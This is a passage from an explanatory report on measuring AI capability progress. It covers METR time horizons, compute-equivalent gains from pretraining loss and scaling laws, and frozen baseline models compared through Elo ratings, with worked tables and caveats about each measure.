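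Longer tasks can raise the ceiling, but measuring how long they take humans requires a lot of work. Three successful attempts at each of 100 week-long tasks would take 12,000 hours, about six years of one person's work, before counting any failures. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. For months-long tasks, it is also unclear what the number means. METR (2026) points out that most such projects involve other people, while its own tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone. There is also no human time to measure for a task that nobody has ever completed.

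### Whose hours, and on which tasks

Critics ask whose working times set the scale. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The contractors may also have lacked a strong reason to hurry. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses an alternative horizon that compares a model's success rate with that of METR's human testers. It calculates that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of only 36 minutes by this definition if well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The estimated date when models match people would move much less, from early to late 2026.

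METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which can make a task look shorter than it is. METR says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as they usually vary between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

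The trend is more reliable than the individual values because an error that changes every task time by the same proportion cancels out. If a faster group of people needed half as long for every task, every horizon would be half as long, and the ratio between any two models would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the growth. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was. METR acknowledges that a systematic error in its estimates for long tasks could also have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

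How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. METR writes self-contained tasks so that neither the person nor the model needs background knowledge. In ordinary work, people know the code, their colleagues and the project's history. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project would probably need less time, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of that person's normal work.

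The choice of tasks changes the values far more. METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can grade. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those on this suite, but horizons for work that requires looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR says horizons in other fields have grown at similar exponential rates, though their levels differ. It acknowledges that models do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

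The November update therefore includes work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

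Even software test suites can have few tasks near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes observers for drawing sweeping conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks. It also shows that the fitted horizon can differ considerably from the raw results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in almost 60% of its attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it solved no tasks between two and four hours long. METR agrees that the suite had too few long tasks and that any one model's precise horizon deserves little weight.

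The time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can easily check the result and try again, including an attacker probing a computer network. It is far too low for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. METR says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, but that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the suite.

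METR and its critics also disagree about the 80% horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's figures are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. When METR tried other curves and accounted for errors in the human times, the results mostly pointed toward longer 80% horizons. The critic adds that the problem shifts the level of the whole series and changes forecasts by no more than about a year.

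### Whether human time tracks difficulty for machines

A task can take a person all day because it is intellectually hard or because it involves a lot of typing, and the second kind may be easy for models. METR argues that human time still predicts success well for tasks lasting from about a second to more than 20 hours, although in one analysis it calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty. The link does not hold everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly follow working time. The METR researcher who wrote the notes on limitations could not explain why.

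METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily at most other lengths. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

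On the new suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later. Much of that rise was in the range where extra length added little difficulty, so it probably overstates how much the models improved. Recent horizons are well above that range, so each new doubling likely represents a larger improvement than the doublings of 2024.

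The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, compares AI with people using written descriptions instead of hours. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, consist of nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth describes performance equivalent to a human's. The OECD placed the AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The descriptions can stay the same while the tests that provide the evidence change, and they cover skills that can't be measured in time. But experts have to judge when a system has reached a level, and the steps between levels may not be equal. With only five levels, a model could also improve greatly without leaving its level, and the scale ends at human performance, while a measure in hours can keep rising.

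## Measuring progress in equivalent computing power

AI developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or by finding better methods. Equivalent computing power puts both on one scale by converting better methods into the extra computing power the old methods would have needed for the same improvement. A method that does what used to take four times as much computing power has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Like hours of human work, the unit has no upper limit, but evaluators don't have to find people who can do the hardest tasks.

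### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, it is 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate." A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 10% gives 2.30, 50% gives 0.69, and 100% gives zero.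 The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in a test text.

Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly according to a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−a).

E is the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove because some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and the exponent a by training models of several sizes. The exponent is small, so returns diminish quickly. If a = 0.05, doubling compute removes only 3.4% of the loss above the floor.

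Now suppose a new method cuts the loss above the floor by a fraction d with the same compute. To match it, the old method would need a larger amount of compute, C′, such that

A × C′^(−a) = (1 − d) × A × C^(−a), which gives C′ / C = (1 − d)^(−1/a).

This ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, which is measured against a reference year or model. If a new model uses three times the compute of the reference model and its methods have a gain of 4, its effective compute is 12 times that of the reference model.

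The result is very sensitive to the exponent a, because the calculation uses 1/a as a power. A 10% cut in the loss above the floor is equivalent to about 8 times the compute if a = 0.05, but about 6 times if a = 0.06.

| Cut in loss above the floor | Gain if a = 0.05 | Gain if a = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6 |
| 20% | 87 | 41 |
| 30% | 1,250 | 380 |
| 50% | 1,050,000 | 104,000 |

The gap between the two columns widens as progress accumulates, which is awkward for a unit meant to track total change. In doublings of compute, however, one column is always one-sixth lower than the other. For example, halving the loss above the floor takes 20 doublings in one and about 17 in the other. Doublings are therefore the safer way to state a large gain. A publisher should also report the losses themselves, so that others can redo the conversion when researchers revise the exponent.

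### Estimates that depend on scale

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompts or access to tools. Most of the techniques they surveyed raised performance on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

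*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023. Over five years, halving every 8 months would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 180. The ends of the interval give factors of about 20 and 4,100.

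*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives two other figures alongside this one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every 6 months. An estimate based on the prices of open models came to about threefold a year, or a halving every 7½ months. The three figures are closer together than the interval in the 2024 study would suggest, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because the first comes from loss on text, the second from an insider's impression and the third from market prices.

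Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace these gains to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimates implied that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

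Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Transformers had a steeper scaling law, so their advantage grew with the size of the training run. After extrapolating to large runs, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of that gain exists only for large models, and progress for small ones was far slower than the earlier estimates implied.

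Under the scaling law, the gain is the same at every scale if the old and new methods have the same exponent. If the old exponent is 0.05 and the new one is 0.06, the gain is proportional to C^(0.06/0.05 − 1), or C^0.2, where C is compute. The gain then grows fourfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. When the exponents differ, a statement such as "methods improved tenfold" is incomplete without the amount of compute at which it holds.

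Small experiments also give low figures for recent years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations each, combining published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the three- or fourfold a year of the other estimates. The difference could be due to the small scale of the experiments or to measuring performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss.

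Even a company with complete records has to choose how to calculate the gain from better methods. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. The company could instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies repeat such measurements every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the two results should be close.

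Frequent measurement helps track the current pace but can miss part of the total gain. Suppose a new method equals the old one at 10²² operations and has an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05. A company adopts it at that scale, then scales up to 10²⁵. If the company compares each model only with the previous model's method, it finds no gain, because both used the new method, but if it compares with the original method, it finds a fourfold gain. A series meant to track total change therefore needs a fixed reference method. The company must either keep training models with that method at larger scales, which is expensive, or extrapolate its curve far beyond any run anyone has carried out.

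### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders had little information about pretraining loss at the leading companies. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the figures for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure and use it in shared safety standards. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not trained further), starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. On November 24, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

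The table below combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
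| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the public models' loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in effective compute would have made loss fall more slowly each year. The steep line covers nine months at most, so its slope is less certain than the fact that loss fell.

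The same data can illustrate the unit if we assume a floor of zero and an exponent of 0.05. A fall from 0.900 to 0.878 in a year then means that effective compute grew by a factor of 1.6, and a fall from 0.900 to 0.744 means it grew by a factor of 45. The factor of 1.6 is surprisingly low, since researchers credit better methods alone with a threefold gain each year. One possible reason is that OpenAI's models of those years did not make full use of the available compute and methods.

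That would fit with *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which attributes the sudden change mostly to catching up. gw thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. gw is not certain of this but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to beat. If gw is right, the steep line is a poor basis for projections far into the future, although AI may also have sped up the research. The total fall since GPT-4 is the same under either explanation.

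Converting that total into compute is less straightforward, so the table below uses three pairs of assumptions about the loss floor and the exponent. The floor of 0.4 is paired with a higher exponent so that the first and third curves are about equally steep at GPT-4's loss, as they must be to fit the same data there. The last column uses a loss of 0.70 because, according to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at about that level.

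| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Growth in effective compute, 0.91 to 0.76 | Growth in effective compute, 0.91 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 37 | 190 |
| 0 | 0.06 | 20 | 79 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 48 | 360 |

The highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest in the first case and 4.6 times in the second. By all three estimates, effective compute grew at least twentyfold, which may be enough for a rough warning. For finer comparisons, it is better to record the loss itself, since that requires no assumption about the floor.

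### What keeps loss informative and what can distort it

A benchmark task stops being informative once every model succeeds at it, but loss can keep improving because it depends on the probability a model assigns to each correct token. A model that raises this probability from 40% to 47% lowers its loss even if the correct token was already its top guess. Its loss on that token is then 0.76, which still leaves a lot of room for improvement before it reaches zero.

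How much of that room models can use is unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor on loss among four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Near the floor, large increases in compute would bring tiny reductions in loss, much as large gains in capability add few points near the top of a benchmark. Loss can therefore saturate too, though later and more gradually.

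The test text also has to stay out of the training data. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff calling their internal codebase a very good held-out text because they know it isn't public. Secrecy protects the code from web crawlers, but parts of it could still enter the training data if employees let AI agents work on it and OpenAI later trained on records of those sessions.

Loss can also fall without a comparable gain in ability if the test text comes to resemble what models write. Code written by AI agents tends to be regular, and a later model trained on similar output will predict it easily. Testers can avoid this by using text that people wrote before such agents were common, but later models may have been trained on copies of that text or on work derived from it.

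Changes in the training data can have a similar effect even without a leak. A model trained on more code will predict code better but may be no better at anything else. Patel and Han gave up on comparing loss across different training collections for this reason. Some critics made the same objection to OpenAI's chart, because recent models concentrate more on code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence that the problem is small. Across 19 open-weight models, losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated, and the choice of text didn't change the main result. The effect could still be larger at OpenAI, whose training data are private.

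Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) discusses three further doubts about the chart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artifact of measurement, which the newsletter describes as possible but unlikely. OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. The chart also may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

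The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 225. If another tokenizer splits the same passage into 225 longer tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.00. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but would not explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves the problem.

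Testers also have to watch for technical faults. For *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic measured the loss of rival open-weight models on private code and found that some of the software for running them gave faulty results. Magic also converted its test documents into text with a different program from the one it uses for training data, because a model can learn the quirks of the program used on its training data and gain an unfair advantage.

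A company that faces limits based on loss also has a reason to make its loss artificially high. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test that contains one. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they might struggle to decide whether an odd tokenizer or a new training objective was a legitimate choice.

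### What pretraining loss leaves out

Developers hold nearly all the data that such a measure needs. For closed models, outsiders usually can't see the base model, the training compute or the test text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

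On December 4, Anthropic followed OpenAI's example and published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies used different texts and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their levels. A third party could make the levels comparable by running every company's base models on the same private text, which Larsen and colleagues consider fairly easy.

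The more serious limit is that pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

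Anthropic's models show the same pattern. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on that index. Ranking by loss can even put two models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived during that period, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that they improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four capability measures. Anyone who tracked only the loss of OpenAI's models would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

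Ivanov estimated how much such a measure misses, using a simple formula to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from their base models' loss and their release dates. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to closed models.

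Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the compute a model uses while answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on OTIS Mock AIME more than doubled when it had more room to reason, although its pretraining loss was unchanged. Models may also differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that this could explain why the loss of OpenAI's models departed from its earlier trend while capability indexes did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

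Researchers can include these later improvements by measuring the gain on a benchmark or on the ECI instead of on loss, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues did in 2023. For example, they could estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to reach o3's score. The estimate depends on the tests used. Extra reasoning may improve scores on competition mathematics as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would, but barely improve recall of obscure facts. Two models with the same average effective compute can therefore have very different abilities.

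## Frozen models as points of comparison

Evaluators can also compare new models directly with an old one, without using units. A frozen model baseline is an older model kept unchanged and runnable for this purpose. An office that chose its safeguards with GPT-4 in mind could give GPT-4 and today's best model the same tasks, ask judges which answer is better for each task, and report how often the new model wins. The office doesn't need an answer key, and the result is a direct comparison with the model it assessed.

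Evaluators can also use an old model as the fixed point of a scale, giving it a fixed rating and measuring all other ratings relative to it. Or they can treat the old model's performance as a target and record how many months or dollars others need to reach it.

### What a lead in rating points means

Evaluators usually turn comparisons between pairs into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win, is

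share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)).

This is the logistic curve from the earlier sections in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of log-odds. Only the difference between ratings matters, so evaluators have to fix one rating at a chosen value. The ECI needs two anchors, but Elo needs only one because the 400 in the formula already sets the size of a point.

The table below assumes one independent comparison on each of 220 tasks, the number in Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the lead if the comparisons produce the expected result.

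| True lead | Expected share of wins | Expected losses in 220 | Compatible leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 110 | −50 to 50 |
| 200 | 76% | 53 | 150 to 250 |
| 400 | 91% | 20 | 320 to 490 |
| 800 | 99% | 2 | 590 to 1,180 |

At a lead of 800 points, the new model would lose only about two of the 220 comparisons, and the whole estimate depends on those losses. Roughly one time in nine, it would win all 220, and the formula would give an infinite lead. A frozen model therefore becomes less useful as an anchor as newer models improve, just as a test does. Asking more judges about the same 220 pairs of answers helps only a little, because their verdicts tend to agree.

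An anchor stops distinguishing between stronger models sooner when judges make errors. If judges pick the worse answer 5% of the time, even a perfect model wins only 95% of comparisons, which the rating formula converts into a lead of about 510 points, however large the true lead is. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis switched to a variant called Crowd-BT, which also estimates the judges' quality.

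Evaluators can measure larger rating gaps through intermediate models. If C leads B by 400 points and B leads A by 400, C should lead A by 800. With 220 comparisons for each link, the margin of error on the total is about 115 points either way, much narrower than the range in the table. Artificial Analysis routinely builds such chains by favoring pairs of models with similar ratings after a first round spread evenly over opponents.

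A chain of comparisons works only if leads add up, and they may not. Judges might prefer B to A for its layout and C to B for its accuracy, and those preferences may not combine as the formula assumes. Evaluators can check this while the models at the ends of the chain are still fairly close, for instance by testing whether two successive leads of 200 points match a lead of 400 when the end models are compared directly.

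### Anchors for two tests of office work

GDPval-AA uses tasks from OpenAI's GDPval dataset. In the original method, as Epoch AI describes it, an expert in the field ranks two unlabeled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead.

When Artificial Analysis fixed human experts at 1,000 in June 2026, ratings fell by about 250 points. On its leaderboard from early June, Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1,890 and GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had 1,769. After the change, their ratings were 1,638 and 1,531. The gap between them narrowed from 121 points to 107, so Opus's expected share of wins against GPT-5.5 fell only slightly, from 67% to 65%, even though Artificial Analysis had also changed the judges and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250.

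The human anchor was nearly saturated from the start, with Claude Fable 5 already 818 points above it in June. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 1,861 in July, which implies that the model would lose to the human experts on one or two of the 220 tasks. These scores reflect the preferences of AI judges, and an employer comparing the same files might disagree with them.

In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the human anchor with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum effort setting, fixed at 1,600. In late November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866. At 266 points above the anchor, Claude Opus 5.5 should still lose about 39 of 220 comparisons with it, which is enough to estimate the gap well.

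AA-Briefcase has a different anchor, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, with a rating of 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks from simulated office projects. The rating combines a checklist score with comparisons of analysis and presentation, so the formula for expected wins applies only loosely. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1,811. GPT-5.5 is about as far behind it as the human experts were behind the leader on GDPval-AA.

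| Anchor | What stays constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work by human experts | The finished files, which nobody can withdraw | Every new task requires more paid expert work |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | Downloadable weights, which evaluators can run on new tasks | A rating of 1,600 means nothing outside the scale |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | Its stored answers to the 91 tasks | Only OpenAI can run it on new ones |

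Vals AI, another testing company, lists V4.1 Flash as an open-weight model released on September 10, 2026. Artificial Analysis had already chosen an open-weight model to play the customer in an older customer-service test, partly "to ensure consistent checkpoint availability."

A model's name is not enough to identify a baseline. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that DeepSeek's July 2026 update of V4 Flash scored 1,559 on GDPval-AA, while the old version scored 1,189. By the formula, the new version would beat the old one 89% of the time. Likewise, the October version of V4.1 Flash is 146 points above the September version used as the anchor.

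### How ratings move while the anchor stays put

Even with the anchor model's rating fixed at 1,000, every other model's rating still depends on the judges. If a panel prefers a model's work to the anchor's in 80% of comparisons, the model leads by 241 points. If a new panel cares less about layout and prefers the model's work in only 70%, the lead falls by 94 points to 147, even though neither model's answers have changed.

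Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1,720 on AA-Briefcase in July and 1,653 in early December, with the same anchor throughout. The published margin of error is about 8 points, so the 67-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis replaced all three judges in the pairwise comparisons in September and changed the method of fitting the ratings soon afterwards. The two ratings alone can't show how much each change contributed.

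Ratings can shift without a recorded change of method. Fable 5 had 1,818 points on GDPval-AA in mid-June. Opus 5's published lead of 114 points in July implies that Fable 5 had dropped to 1,747. The human anchor stayed at 1,000, and the version history lists no change to the test between those dates. Comparisons with newly added models may have changed the fitted ratings, or Artificial Analysis may have run Fable 5 again.

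Evaluators can measure the effect of a new panel of judges by having the old and new judges rate the same stored pairs of answers and publishing both sets of ratings. They have to do this while the old judges are still available. Artificial Analysis has already had to replace a GDPval-AA judge because its developer withdrew it.

### Keeping an old model runnable

Companies retire closed models quickly. The table below gives the date in each version's name and the date its developer stopped or plans to stop offering it through the API, which evaluators use. The Claude dates come from two editions of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the date for GPT-5.1 comes from OpenAI's shutdown schedule. *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the date for GPT-5.

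| Model | Version date | API retirement date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the two anchors of the ECI. Their existing scores remain valid, but once GPT-5 is no longer available, outside evaluators won't be able to run either anchor on a new benchmark. Any later revision of the distance between them will have to rely on other models' scores.

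A closed model can also change while it is still available. Short names such as "gpt-5-mini" are aliases for dated versions, and a developer can point an alias at a newer version. Evaluators should request the dated version. They still can't inspect what runs on the developer's servers, but they can repeat a small set of tasks every month and look for changes in the results that are larger than the usual variation between runs.

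Downloaded weights avoid both problems. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm years later that the weights have not changed. An archive should also include the tokenizer, the recommended settings and the software that runs the model, because the same weights can produce worse answers in faulty software, as Magic found with its rivals' models.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available, and lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retirement. Elsewhere, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, the promise preserves a baseline that outside evaluators cannot use. A commitment to run retired models on new tests at an evaluator's request would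 help more, and would not require the company to keep those models available to the public.

Retiring a model from a chat app disrupts measurement less than retiring it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left the API unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). It had withdrawn the model once before and restored it after some paying users asked for more time. Evaluators are a much smaller group of customers, so they can't count on having similar influence.

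Evaluators get some warning before a model is retired: six months for GPT-5.1, but only two for Claude Sonnet 4. In that time, they can run the model on a reserve of unused tasks and store the answers for later comparisons. They can also compare it extensively with an open-weight model of similar strength, which can then replace it as the baseline.

### Which tools the old model should get

Whether to give an old model a new harness depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An office that assessed a 2024 model with 2024 tools should keep that model and those tools to measure total change since its decision. To measure how much the models themselves have improved, an evaluator should give the old and new models the same modern tools.

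Suppose the old model has a rating of 1,000 with its original tools and 1,150 with today's, while the new model has 1,500 with today's. The total gain is 500 points. Upgrading the tools first attributes 150 points to the tools and 350 to the model. If the new model would reach only 1,250 with the old tools, switching models first attributes 250 points to each. The total is the same in either order, so an evaluator should report it before the split.

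There is little direct evidence on how new tools affect old models. The techniques that Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed in 2023 brought large gains, but the harness changes that Epoch AI and METR tested later had smaller effects.

A tool helps a model only if the model uses it well. In AA-Briefcase, models can view images of their finished documents before submitting them. When the test launched, Claude Fable 5 viewed these images about 21 times per task and tied for the best presentation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview viewed them about once in ten tasks and often submitted files it had never looked at. Allowing more turns doesn't guarantee better work either. Gemini 3.5 Flash took about 88 turns per task, among the most of any model, and scored about 720 points below Fable 5.

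The amount of reasoning strongly affects a model's rating, at least for recent models. Claude Opus 5's ratings on GDPval-AA span 407 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, which means the highest setting should beat the lowest 91% of the time. A baseline recorded only as "Opus 5", without its effort setting, could be almost anywhere in that range.

### Months and dollars needed to catch up

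An old model's performance can also be a target for cheaper models. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 narrowly beat Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at an average cost of $2.03 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. The price of roughly that level of performance had therefore fallen by 26% in the six weeks since Fable 5's release. A series of such prices can continue long after the old model has stopped being a useful opponent, but it also falls when a company accepts a lower profit, and it doesn't reflect new abilities at the frontier.

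The same idea can measure the lag between open-weight and closed models in calendar time. An analyst takes the best open-weight model's score today, finds the date a closed model first reached it, and counts the months since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis' scores this way and estimated on December 3 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the October lag at six to seven months.

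How far open-weight models lag depends on the skill. On GDPval-AA, Kimi K3.1 Pro is statistically tied with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out only a month earlier. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, compared an earlier open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher on OTIS Mock AIME, a math test (97% to 92%), but lower on PortBench, CAISI's own software engineering test (44% to 60%).

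The lag between frontier and open-weight models is useful for planning because it estimates how long a newly discovered danger will be limited to models behind a company's safeguards before anyone can download one that poses it. It is a poor measure of progress because it can stay the same while progress speeds up. At 14 ECI points a year, open-weight models six months behind the frontier trail by 7 points. If both groups speed up to 28 points a year and the lag stays at six months, the gap grows to 14 points. A chart of the lag would stay flat, but the best open-weight model's lead over a frozen GPT-4 would grow twice as fast as before.

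## Whether the measures agree with one another and with real work

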